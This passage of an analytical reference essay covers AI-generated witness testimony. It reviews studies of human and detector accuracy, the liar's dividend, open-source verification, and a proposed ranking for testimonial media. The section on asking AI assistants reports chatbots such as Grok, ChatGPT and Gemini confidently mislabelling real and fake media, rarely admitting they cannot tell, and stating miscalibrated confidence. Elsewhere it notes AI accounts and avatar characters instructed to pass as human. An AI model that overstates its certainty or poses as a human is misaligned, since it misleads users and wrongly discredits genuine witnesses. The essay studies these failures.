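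*Burnley* could come close to this if the recorded call is ever shown to be a clone, although a judge, not a jury, accepted it. Accepting a convincing fake that nobody had evidence against would be just as unjust, but it would not support the draft, since the fake would pass both tests. It would instead be a reason to fund forensic help for courts and poor litigants.

Researchers are unlikely to find the decisive case by counting published opinions, because judges often rule on evidence orally and parties settle. Judge Erica Yew of California told NBC News that she knew of no place where courts could report the deepfakes they encounter. A confidential register of these reports, including fakes discovered only after a verdict, would give the committee better evidence than another survey of challenges.

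## Whether people and detectors can recognise a synthetic witness

In most recent studies, people correctly tell genuine media from AI-generated media a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors range from useful to worthless, depending on which generator made the clip and how the file has been changed since. None of the studies described here tested the most important case, a clip of a stranger telling the camera what he saw.

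Reliable recognition would change each of the four answers differently. Courts would gain the most, because Rule 901 often leaves jurors to tell a real recording from a fake. If they could do so reliably, the draft Rule 901(c) would be mostly unnecessary. Platforms could label synthetic soldiers without relying on the makers to disclose them, though labelled videos still have some influence and a detector can't identify who wrote the words. Refusal by the large companies would matter less, since platforms could also catch fakes from open-weight models, but only after someone had uploaded them. A soldier could prove his video genuine without a special camera that signs its recordings, though a signed record would still show when the video was recorded.

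### How often people are right

In the largest of these studies, which Legal Theory Blog summarises, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, participants did modestly but significantly worse than chance. They performed at chance on images and audio, where they too readily accepted synthetic items, and below chance on video and text, because they too readily dismissed genuine items as fabricated.

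Participants with legal training did no better than those without it, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. They became less confident after completing the task, but the drop had little to do with how well each person had done. A judge's confidence about a video is therefore no more reliable than a juror's.

A score below 50% means that people relied on misleading signs. With 28 items across four media, a few odd-looking genuine videos could produce that result, so it would be risky to conclude that people generally disbelieve real video. Studies with more items have found different results.

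Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested still photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. They paired 200 real photographs with 1,200 synthetic ones from six generators. Each of 136 lay participants judged ten real and ten synthetic images. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but they caught 93.0% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

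Two studies tested whether people could tell real video from synthetic, using short, silent clips. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 clips of films, historical scenes and landscapes, and the viewers were right 60% of the time. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults everyday scenes, with synthetic versions from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and the viewers were right 62.5% of the time.

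The material closest to testimony is in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026). Every clip shows one person speaking straight to the camera, in an official statement or in a studio interview. The collection has 271 real clips and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. People caught 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other deepfake collections.

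A fair test of whether people can recognise synthetic items compares how often they call those items fake with how often they call genuine ones fake. Someone who was only guessing would call both fake at the same rate. In Shykula and colleagues' study, viewers called 52.6% of the synthetic clips fake but only 24% of the real ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The paper calls 52.6% "near chance", but that is true only for someone who calls half of all clips fake.

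| Material | Synthetic items called fake | Genuine items called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, all six generators (Tan and colleagues) | 65% | 36% |
| Photographs, Gemini 3 Pro only (Tan and colleagues) | 49% | 36% |
| Silent clips, all techniques (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 57% | 36% |
| Silent clips, text-to-video with Veo 3 (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 43% | 36% |
| Silent clips of one person speaking (Shykula and colleagues) | 53% | 24% |

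People can tell synthetic from genuine to some extent in every row, but only barely against the best generators. Even the detection rates in the last row would be a poor basis for doubting a soldier. If 100 of 1,000 soldiers' clips were synthetic, viewers with those rates would flag about 53 of the fakes and 216 of the 900 genuine clips, so about four in five of the clips they flagged would be genuine.

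### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from which generator made the video. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made synthetic videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies from the first frames of real footage. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as synthetic, but 52.9% of those from commercial ones. They recognised 40.7% of the clips from Seedance 2.0, a version of the generator that Russian sources were already using.

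Researchers also choose their fakes differently. Tan and colleagues used the first valid image each generator produced, while the designers working with Sarfraz and colleagues made several candidates and kept the best. A propagandist would also keep the best, so tests that use unselected images probably overstate how well viewers can spot fakes.

Sarfraz and colleagues found that people recognised as fake 79% of the clips generated from a still image and 43% of those generated from text alone. But different models made the two sets, so the gap may come from the models rather than the technique. The reviewers in Liang and colleagues' study did badly at spotting fakes even though all the fakes had been generated from an image.

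People's accuracy on genuine items also varies. Participants in Tan and colleagues' study wrongly rejected 51.3% of real receipts, often because of creases and crooked text, which are normal on a receipt. Sarfraz and colleagues found that people mistook about half of the real landscape clips for AI. On average, their participants missed 43% of the synthetic clips and rejected 36% of the real ones, so the averages don't show the general bias towards suspecting AI that they describe.

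Studies also disagree about whether confidence is related to accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from about 30% among people who were nearly guessing to 82% among those who were completely certain, but Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found almost no relationship. One possible reason is that some of the photographs were easy and people could tell which ones. Xue and colleagues' participants predicted their own scores well on average but overestimated their rank among other people by almost 13 percentile points. Those who were too certain about individual clips were more willing to share them and more inclined to call them human-made. Participants who reported more AI literacy were also more overconfident.

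### What sound and conversation add

Real testimony usually includes a voice, which the silent clips leave out. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) used a seven-minute lesson about viruses, delivered to camera by an actor. In the most relevant of their three experiments, 365 Americans watched the original or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Afterwards, 54% of those who saw the fully synthetic version thought the video had been digitally altered, compared with 14% of those who saw the original. Another 39% of the original's viewers were unsure.

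Suspicion did only limited damage to the message's credibility, which viewers rated 6.18 out of 7 for the original and 5.64 for the fully synthetic version. The researchers collected these data in 2023, using fakes made with tools that look crude today, so current fakes would probably arouse less suspicion.

Another of their experiments suggests that viewers might wrongly suspect a real witness's video of being altered. When the researchers delayed the sound of the original by one second, 41% of viewers thought someone had altered the video, compared with 10% for the version in sync. Those 41% were right, because the researchers had added the delay, but a poor connection can cause the same fault in an honest interview.

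People may do much better when they can talk to the speaker. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) had 200 people hold video calls with invented characters whose faces came from HeyGen and another avatar company, Tavus. Nobody had told the participants that they would meet an AI, and the characters were instructed to pass as human. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had noticed the AI within ten seconds, and only 1% said they had never noticed. They most often mentioned unnatural movement and tone of voice. The characters also took almost four seconds to reply on average, compared with about a quarter of a second in human conversation.

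These figures are less impressive than they look, because Barrington and colleagues gave the answer away by asking participants how long they had taken to realise that they were talking to an AI, and no participant spoke to a real person for comparison. Still, the result supports interviewers insisting on a live call before publishing a soldier's story.

Text offers readers the fewest signs that it is synthetic. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell news written by six language models from news written by humans. This fits the Zurich experiment on Reddit, in which no user voiced a suspicion about the AI accounts.

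### How detectors work

Most detectors are trained on large collections of genuine and synthetic clips to find traces that separate the two, such as unusual noise in the picture or small changes in a face from one frame to the next. They then use these traces to score new clips. This method needs no information about the speaker, so it can work on an invented conscript. But it can fail if a new generator leaves different traces or if compression erases the traces.

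A second method compares the mouth with the voice. Lips close to make a "p" or a "b", for example, so a sound without the matching movement is suspicious. The method is best suited to a borrowed likeness, where someone has put new words over an existing face, but it can also work on an invented witness. Generators such as Veo 3 produce the speech and the lip movements together, which leaves fewer mismatches. The method may also flag genuine footage with dubbed or delayed sound.

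A third method models one known person. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) describes software that learns how that person's face moves during speech, then measures how closely a new clip matches those movements. On Sora 2 clips of three public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, it achieved an average AUC of 94.44%, while earlier detectors failed. AUC is the chance that a detector will rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, so 50% is no better than guessing.

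An invented witness has no genuine recordings for such a model to learn from. Ten clips of the same invented face might match perfectly, but that would show only that they came from the same source. The method is more useful to a real soldier, who could supply old videos of himself to answer a claim that he doesn't exist or to challenge a clip that uses his face.

### Accuracy on new generators and shared clips

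Detectors that do well on older deepfakes often fail on new ones. Shykula and colleagues tested nine publicly available detectors, all trained on a collection of face manipulations from 2019. DFD-FCG scored an AUC of 94.3% on another deepfake collection but 49.8% on the new clips of people speaking. The best detector, GenD-PE, fell from 89.9% to 69.7%. Adjusted to make both kinds of error equally often, it would miss 36% of the fakes and flag 36% of the genuine clips. The human viewers did almost exactly as well, with two error rates that also average 36%.

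The detectors did worst on clips from commercial generators, where two of them had AUCs of 34.5% and 48.3%. The lower figure means that, given a real clip and a fake one, the detector usually rated the real one as more likely to be fake.

A detector's results can also differ greatly between tests, so a good score on one may not predict its score on another. In *SynthForensics* (2026), which uses synthetic videos of people, the detector GenConViT averaged 92.7 out of 100 across eight text-to-video generators. When Barrington and colleagues ran two versions of GenConViT on their video calls, its AUC was between 32% and 67%.

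Barrington and colleagues had more success with the transcripts. When each detector was set to produce false positives and false negatives at equal rates, one text detector was wrong 8% of the time on the HeyGen calls, compared with 23% for the best audio detector and 33% for the best video detector. But language models had written the characters' lines, and a text detector would have no machine-written text to detect if a propagandist wrote the conscript's lines himself.

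Most viewers see a clip after several people have reposted it. Liang and colleagues simulated the changes that reposting causes in a video. They tested five setups of AI models that other researchers had trained specifically to detect synthetic video, and the share of fakes these setups caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Reposting can erase the noise patterns that some detectors look for. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) illustrates this by compressing a real and a synthetic frame 20 times.

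In the same tests, effects that smartphone cameras commonly add also raised one detector's false-alarm rate on real videos by 39 percentage points and another's by 19.5. Two other detectors, which reason about what a scene shows, caught fewer fakes when the videos depicted socially sensitive events, and one's detection rate fell to about a third of its usual level. *Reality Perception Gap* attributes this to poor picture quality, chaotic movement and plausible stories, which are normal in real footage of such events, including video a soldier films in a moving vehicle.

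### Asking an AI assistant

Many users ask a chatbot instead of a specialised detector, as X users asked Grok about the weeping soldiers. In *AI Fools Itself*, the NewsGuard test of Sora videos mentioned earlier, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Gemini recognised every video that still had its watermark. Without the watermark it failed in 78% of tests, a lower rate than the other two. Grok mistook one watermark for the logo of "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist.

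The assistants rarely disclosed that they couldn't identify AI-generated videos. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%, although OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. The failure rates include refusals to answer, which are less harmful than wrong answers. The test had no genuine videos, so an assistant that labelled every video fake would have passed.

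Tan and colleagues did include genuine photographs. Four assistants judged the whole set and never called a real photograph synthetic, but they caught only 44% of the fakes on average, and 5.9% of those from Gemini 3 Pro's image generator. The assistants tended to miss the same images, which limits the benefit of asking a second one. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. Their stated confidence was also misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence five out of seven, and 29% of the time when it rated it seven.

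A forger can also support an invented soldier's testimony with a fake identity card or call-up notice. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 600 synthetic images of official notices, certificates, receipts, chats and news pages, all made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, and 450 real images of the same types. The table gives some of the results.

| Who judged the images | Fakes caught | False alarms |
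|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 86.3% | 79.6% |
| Average of 15 assistants | 31.2% | 17.1% |
| Hive, a commercial detector | 75.2% | 0.9% |
| Human annotators, by majority vote | 63.0% | 27.0% |

Llama detected the most fakes in this table only because it classified nearly everything as fake. When Yang and colleagues capped false alarms at 5%, the 15 assistants detected 10.5% of the fakes on average. Hive's result shows that a specialised product can be much better than a typical chatbot, at least on images from one generator. The large gap between Claude and GPT suggests that assistants do not have to fail at this task, and companies have released newer ones since these tests.

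Assistants can also discredit genuine footage. Full Fact put questions about circulating claims to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok said an AI-generated video of the British politician Keir Starmer responding to criticism was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, calling real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and repeated it after Full Fact published a correction. The failure rate is unknown because the number of correct answers is missing. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had supplied links instead of files and had not used the ordinary ChatGPT product. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims.

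Assistants are better at checking claims than at judging whether a video is real. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. A chatbot can look up published reporting to check a claim, but not to judge the texture of a soldier's skin. A user who saw the 23-year-old conscript would therefore have done better to ask what Ukraine's minimum conscription age was than whether the video was real.

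### A test with real and invented witnesses

Each existing study lacks something essential. Shykula and colleagues used five-second silent clips of people speaking, so viewers never heard an account. Wegmann and colleagues used a full speech with sound, but the speaker was teaching, and the technology is old. Spearing and colleagues used an eyewitness account in which a synthetic woman accused a politician, but they mainly measured belief in the accusation.

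A better test could start with a staged event, such as a theft in a lecture hall, so that the researchers know what happened. Three hundred people who were there would film themselves describing it on their own phones, and the researchers would ask some of them to lie. For each person, current generators would produce an invented witness who speaks the same words. Any difference in how viewers judge the two must then come from the face, the voice or the setting. Other invented witnesses would speak lines written by a language model. The researchers would make several versions of each fake and keep the most convincing, as a propagandist would.

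Members of the public, journalists and judges would then watch the clips with sound. Some would be told beforehand that the set contained fakes, while others would only be asked afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong. Detectors and AI assistants would judge the same files, as originals and after several rounds of reposting. At least one generator should be newer than every detector in the test.

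The number of genuine witnesses matters more than the number of viewers. A detector that raised no false alarms on 300 genuine clips could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1%. The researchers should also report false alarms separately for people with old phones, strong accents or visible distress. Precise estimates for these groups would require more than 300 witnesses.

A detector that flagged 90% of fake clips and only 1% of genuine ones, even after reposting, would be good enough to help platforms choose clips for human review. If 100 of 1,000 clips were fake, it would flag 90 of them and nine genuine ones. If it were this accurate only on the original files, platforms would have to run it at upload, and fact-checkers could not rely on it for copies that had been reposted many times.

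## How to rank testimonial media without discrediting real witnesses

Most clips that reach a platform or an AI assistant come without a signature, a reliable detector result or a witness to question. The system must still decide which ones to show first and what to tell a user who asks about them. It can spread testimony from invented soldiers if it accepts clips too readily, but rejecting them too readily hides the testimony of real soldiers and helps the officers they accuse. A sensible ranking depends mainly on whether someone can question the speaker and whether independent evidence supports the account. Many clips will remain marked "unknown".

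### What people gain by crying "deepfake"

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) reported the first experiments on how much a politician gains by calling genuine evidence fake. They surveyed 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Most read about it, while 3,467 watched a video. In four of the five experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others read an invented statement that called the story false and either stressed how uncertain all information has become or blamed political opponents.

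After a text report, the two kinds of statement raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. After a video report, only one of four tests showed a benefit. That test used the statement that blamed opponents and took place just after the November 2022 elections.

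The evidence that the statements changed what people believed is weaker. In one experiment, 44% of those who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% and 35% in the two groups that read false claims. The three other experiments that compared false claims with silence used a vaguer question and found no significant change. Alleging misinformation worked better than an apology by 0.10 standard deviations but not significantly better than a plain denial, so claims of fakery may add little to an ordinary lie. A fact-check removed the politician's gain in the one experiment that tested it, though that gain was small.

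These experiments predate generators that can depict a soldier from a one-sentence prompt, and later work on video is less reassuring. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read the deepfake claim also judged the genuine clips more likely to be manipulated.

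But an apology confirms the bad behaviour, whereas Schiff and colleagues compared false claims about video with silence, which does not confirm it. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that belief in manipulation explains only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership scores. Much of the rest may be due to the admission in the apology.

Dismissing an authentic recording as AI-generated can also fail. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, although it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's post on X. Of these, 91.4% distrusted him and 1.9% believed him. Many replied that AI could not yet produce the recording's overlapping voices and inside jokes, an argument that gets weaker every year. Others cited his reputation.

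Reputation mattered even more when the recording was fake. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a cloned recording in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order an attack on civilians. Most of the top replies expressed distrust of the post, but only about 10% of the reasons Mohamed identified concerned AI, while 37% concerned the presenter's motives. People who reply to political posts are not typical of the public. Still, if viewers mostly judge a recording by who shares it, they will doubt genuine witnesses whenever someone unpopular shares their evidence.

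Suspicion can also hurt the publisher. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality were both about ten percentage points lower among readers who believed the image was AI-made, even when the photograph was authentic. The researchers assigned only the pictures, so this difference may arise because readers who already disliked the outlet were quicker to suspect its photograph.

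### Genuine evidence from Minab, Gaza and Tehran

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a study by Alimardani and Rigot (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the aftermath of American strikes that hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but investigators later confirmed it was authentic.

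The Iranian state has long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication, so people had good reason to distrust the minister. But that had no bearing on whether the graves existed, and the families of the dead had to prove their loss because the minister had posted the picture.

Real speakers can also be dismissed as fake. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old displaced from northern Gaza by the war, went online to raise money for food. Accounts on Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the writing on his blanket was garbled, but misspelled English is common on cheap textiles. A gibberish name tape had helped expose one of the fake American soldiers, but in Ismail's case the same kind of clue led to a cruel mistake.

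People sometimes alter a genuine image to discredit it. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. The altered photograph circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were synthetic. An investigator traced the original, but the altered version remained online. A system that finds signs of AI in a picture should therefore look for an earlier version before it casts doubt on the event.

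Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation can succeed even if someone later disproves it, because it only has to create "an interval of doubt". Their study is a collection of cases, so it can't show how often this happens or how many people change their minds. The accusers in these cases include governments, opponents of governments and strangers who think they have spotted a mistake.

Accusers have also begun to imitate forensic analysis. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) gives an example from a 1 March strike on a Tehran square. An X user posted coloured "heatmaps" of photographs of the strike, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, as evidence that AI had made the photographs. Two specialists who examined the heatmaps found that they didn't look like real forensic output, and one believed AI had generated them.

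Better evidence was already available in a second photographer's picture of the same scene, taken seconds later from another position. Both men supplied the same agency, so their pictures were not fully independent, but two matching views are much harder to fake than one.

In another case, an account ran a real forensic tool on a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original *New York Times* photograph. The result was meaningless because screenshots add their own compression marks, but the account's thread got more than 600,000 views. An AI assistant that guesses from a picture's appearance whether it is fake can give accusers equally unreliable evidence.

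### How investigators check an account

Human rights investigators had to deal with anonymous videos long before people could fabricate a witness with AI. Their main guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley. It divides verification into checks of the source, the file and the content.

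Suppose a man in an online video says he watched soldiers burn houses in his village. Investigators first save the page, because platforms often delete violent material. They then look for the earliest copy, which the Protocol recommends calling the "first copy found online" because the video may have passed through private messages before anyone posted it. They also read the account's other posts for signs that its owner is in that country, and look for links to a party in the conflict. An unknown author makes the work harder but does not generally make the video unusable.

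The file may contain a time, a place or the name of a device. Platforms often strip this information, in which case the Protocol tells investigators to find other ways of checking the item. Investigators also compute a hash when they save the file. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) notes that the hash can show that nobody has changed the file since then, but not that it was authentic when first uploaded.

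Investigators can next check place and time by matching a ridge or a tower to a map and estimating the hour from the length of shadows. These methods show where and when the man filmed his testimony, which may not be where or when the event happened, because he may have fled first. It is more useful to check what he describes. Satellite images may show whether houses burned there that week, and a map may show whether he could have seen them from where he says he stood. Precise claims are easier to test. The Protocol notes that investigators tend to trust accounts written soon after an event more than those written much later.

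Corroboration must come from outside the video. Ten posts that repeat it are still one source, a problem the Protocol calls circular reporting. Missing corroboration can also reflect what people are willing to publish. For example, the Protocol notes that an online search about rape may turn up little about male victims, older women or rape within marriage.

Checking testimony must not endanger the witness. In January 2026, during the Iranian government's crackdown on protesters, people in Shiraz sent out photographs that showed only blood on the pavement. Anyone who raised a phone higher risked being seen, and guards at checkpoints detained people whose phones held protest footage. An investigator who asked for a recognisable landmark would have been asking them to take that risk. It is safer to question a witness privately and publish only the result. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps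 such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt recordings and control the identifying data attached to them.

Detectors can help with part of this work. In 2023 WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with forensic experts, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*. Based on the Force's cases, WITNESS (2025) reports that detectors do very well when a person speaks straight to the camera with clear sound, but worse on poor footage, layered edits and a wider range of languages. Newer generators have since defeated many public detectors even on footage of people speaking to the camera.

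Dashti would give detectors a limited role at the International Criminal Court. The party offering a recording would first explain where it came from. An opponent who calls it synthetic would then have to give a concrete reason before the judges examined it more closely, much as the Iowa courts expected in *State v. Amyda*. A detector's alert could be such a reason, but Dashti warns against reading the detector's score as the probability that an item is fake.

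### What a detector's flag is worth

The value of a flag depends on what share of the clips is synthetic. The table shows results for a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. It is applied to two invented collections of 1,000 clips each, one 30% synthetic and the other 2%.

| | 300 synthetic clips | 20 synthetic clips |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clips flagged | 240 | 16 |
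| Genuine clips flagged | 35 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 87% | 25% |
| Synthetic clips passed | 60 | 4 |
| Genuine clips passed | 665 | 931 |
| Share of passed clips that are synthetic | 8% | 0.4% |

The detector is equally accurate in both collections, but a flag is strong evidence that a video is synthetic in the first and weak evidence in the second. The first might resemble a feed of anonymous accounts that post videos of weeping soldiers, and the second a folder of videos that refugees gave to a lawyer. Nobody knows the real proportions of synthetic videos in such collections. This is one reason to examine the source before running the detector.

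An account that passes the detector can still be false. Suppose that 15% of genuine speakers are mistaken or lying, and that the detector wrongly flags them at the same rate as other genuine speakers. In the second collection, about 140 of the 931 genuine clips that pass would then contain a false account, compared with four synthetic clips that pass.

Hiding every flagged clip in that collection would stop 16 fakes but also hide about 42 genuine, accurate accounts. A platform would do better to follow up, for example by asking each flagged speaker for a live video call. Suppose 95% of genuine speakers passed, but only 5% of the people behind synthetic clips did. About 47 genuine speakers and one fake would pass, so a flagged speaker who passed would be about 98% likely to be genuine. Some real witnesses can't safely take a call, and the platform should not count their absence as a failure.

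### An ordering for testimonial media

The ordering below is this reference's own synthesis, and no organisation named here has adopted it. To use it, a system should judge authenticity and truth separately, record each as supported, unknown or doubtful, and give its reason. It should judge truth one claim at a time, because a satellite image can confirm a fire without showing who lit it.

1. **Questioned and corroborated.** Someone independent has questioned the speaker, and outside evidence supports the claim.
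2. **Corroborated only.** Outside evidence supports the claim, but nobody can question the speaker, who may be dead, in prison or in hiding.
3. **Questioned only.** Someone accountable has questioned the speaker, but nothing else supports the claim yet.
4. **Unknown.** Nobody has questioned the speaker, and there is no specific evidence for or against the claim.
5. **Doubtful.** A specific fact counts against the speaker's identity or the claim.

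Corroboration ranks above questioning the speaker because people are poor at spotting liars, and a liar can't change independent evidence such as a satellite image. But a forger can write a script about a real fire that was already in the news, so corroboration supports the speaker's authenticity only if it confirms something a forger could not have copied from published reports.

The ranking excludes disclosed re-creations and clips shown to be synthetic. A re-creation may be moving and accurate, but it adds no evidence to the documents or memories its makers used. A system can rank those sources instead.

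A missing signature should not lower a clip's rank. Dashti likewise treats missing credentials as usually neutral, especially for old, reposted or conflict-zone material. The exception is a file that should have had a record and shows signs that someone removed it. A valid signature supports a claim about where the file came from, but not the speaker's story.

A detector's flag should prompt a check, but the flag alone shouldn't make a clip doubtful, so some fakes will remain at "unknown". A second reason for doubt can justify a lower rank, for example if the same account has posted dozens of clips of near-identical soldiers. Tears, confidence, detail and picture quality shouldn't raise a clip's rank, since a generator can produce them all.

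The number of clips shouldn't raise their ranking either. A thousand anonymous clips might come from a thousand unhappy soldiers or from one office, and nobody can tell which from the count alone. A platform could pick 20 at random and try to reach the speakers.

Users also need to see when a clip's status is "unknown". If a system labelled only the doubtful clips, viewers might assume the unknown ones were verified. In an experiment with Instagram-style posts, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, found that labels made AI images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations and made unlabelled images seem more authentic by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 people, reports a similar effect and also finds that labels reduced belief in posts whose claims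 were true. A label should also specify whether the doubt concerns the image or the claim.

### Four test clips

| Clip | Authenticity | Truth | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged soldier, with a valid camera signature | Unknown, because the signature does not identify him | Unknown | 4 |
| Refugee, with no signature | Supported by an interviewer | Attack supported, attackers unknown | 1 for the attack, 3 for who did it |
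| Labelled avatar of a dead reporter | Openly synthetic | Depends on the sources behind the script | Outside |
| Anonymous conscript | Unknown | Unknown | 4 |

**The staged soldier.** The actor from the earlier example claims that his officers abandoned him near Pokrovsk. Staged war footage is older than generative AI. The Lieber Institute's *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations* connects the Berkeley Protocol with the problem raised by the "Syrian Hero Boy" video, which a Norwegian film crew shot with actors. A system that rewarded signatures would put the false soldier near the top. This ranking places him with any other stranger, and he would fall to the fifth rank if his supposed brigade showed that he had never served in it.

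An assistant could tell the user: "A real camera recorded this, and nobody has altered the file since. That doesn't show who the man is or whether he was near Pokrovsk. I found no independent support for his story."

A refugee films herself on an old phone and says that armed men burned her village. A messaging app has stripped the file's metadata, and an AI detector flags the compressed copy. A human rights group has interviewed her privately, and satellite images show new burn damage in a part of the village that no news report had mentioned. The interview and the images outweigh the flag, but neither shows who set the fires.

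The assistant should not try to identify her face or work out where she is now. It could answer: "A human rights group says it has interviewed this woman, and satellite images support her account of the fire. I found no independent evidence of who was responsible. The file has no signature, which is common and no reason to doubt her."

If no group had interviewed her and no images existed, she would be in the fourth rank with the staged soldier. That is unfair to her, but the assistant would have no basis for telling them apart. It could at least avoid calling her a likely fake.

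A family publishes a video in which a dead reporter describes his last day at the front. They state in a notice that AI made the video and that his brother wrote the words. If a user asks what happened that day, the assistant should not cite the avatar as a witness. It could answer: "This is a re-creation, and the reporter never said these words. His brother based them on the reporter's last messages, which the family has published." It can then rank the messages, which may be good evidence.

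If a living survivor speaks through a synthetic face, the assistant should rank her account by who has questioned her and what evidence supports it.

**The conscript.** A new account posts a video of a young man in a moving vehicle who gives no name or unit and says he has had no training. Nothing contradicts him. A user asks whether the video is real, and the honest reply is, "I don't know. I can't identify this man, and nobody seems to have spoken to him. The video alone is not good evidence about how the army trains soldiers." The assistant could then look for better evidence on training, such as interviews with named soldiers.

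The viral clip of the weeping conscript ranks lower because his face was traced to a Russian streamer and he was too young for Ukraine's draft. An assistant should give the user these reasons, which the user can check, instead of a detector's percentage.

### Does this favour well-resourced sources?

A government can reach the upper ranks much more easily than a refugee can. It has spokespeople to answer questions, satellite images to release and staff to organise both. It may also be able to stop others from collecting evidence. Alimardani and Rigot report that Ethiopia cut communications during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022, probably to hide atrocities. During the Iran war, a shutdown reduced internet connections in Iran to about 1% of their usual level, according to anlen and Alimardani.

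The ordering partly limits this advantage. It gives no credit for official rank, so a spokesman who was nowhere near the school in Minab has to say who told him what happened there. It also lets a local group question a frightened witness on everyone else's behalf.

A system should judge what a source provides against what that source could have provided. Dashti makes this argument for courts, where prosecutors and institutional investigators usually have better means of preserving evidence than displaced witnesses or defence teams. If an army films an operation and releases only ten seconds of it, a system should ask about the rest, but a refugee who sends a ten-second clip from an old phone may have no more footage.

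Dashti also argues that judges should not dismiss a challenge as too vague when the other side holds the original files. By the same reasoning, a lack of evidence from a sealed-off region should not count against people who accuse the government that sealed it.

Honest accounts from closed regions will often remain at "unknown", and an assistant that showed only its three best-supported sources would hide them almost as effectively as labeling them false. It could reserve some space for people who say they were present, mark their accounts as unchecked and explain who is blocking access. Propagandists would try to fill that space, so platforms could send human reviewers to these accounts first. One conversation with the person who interviewed a refugee may change how her account is ranked, while another check of a well-documented official statement probably won't change anything.
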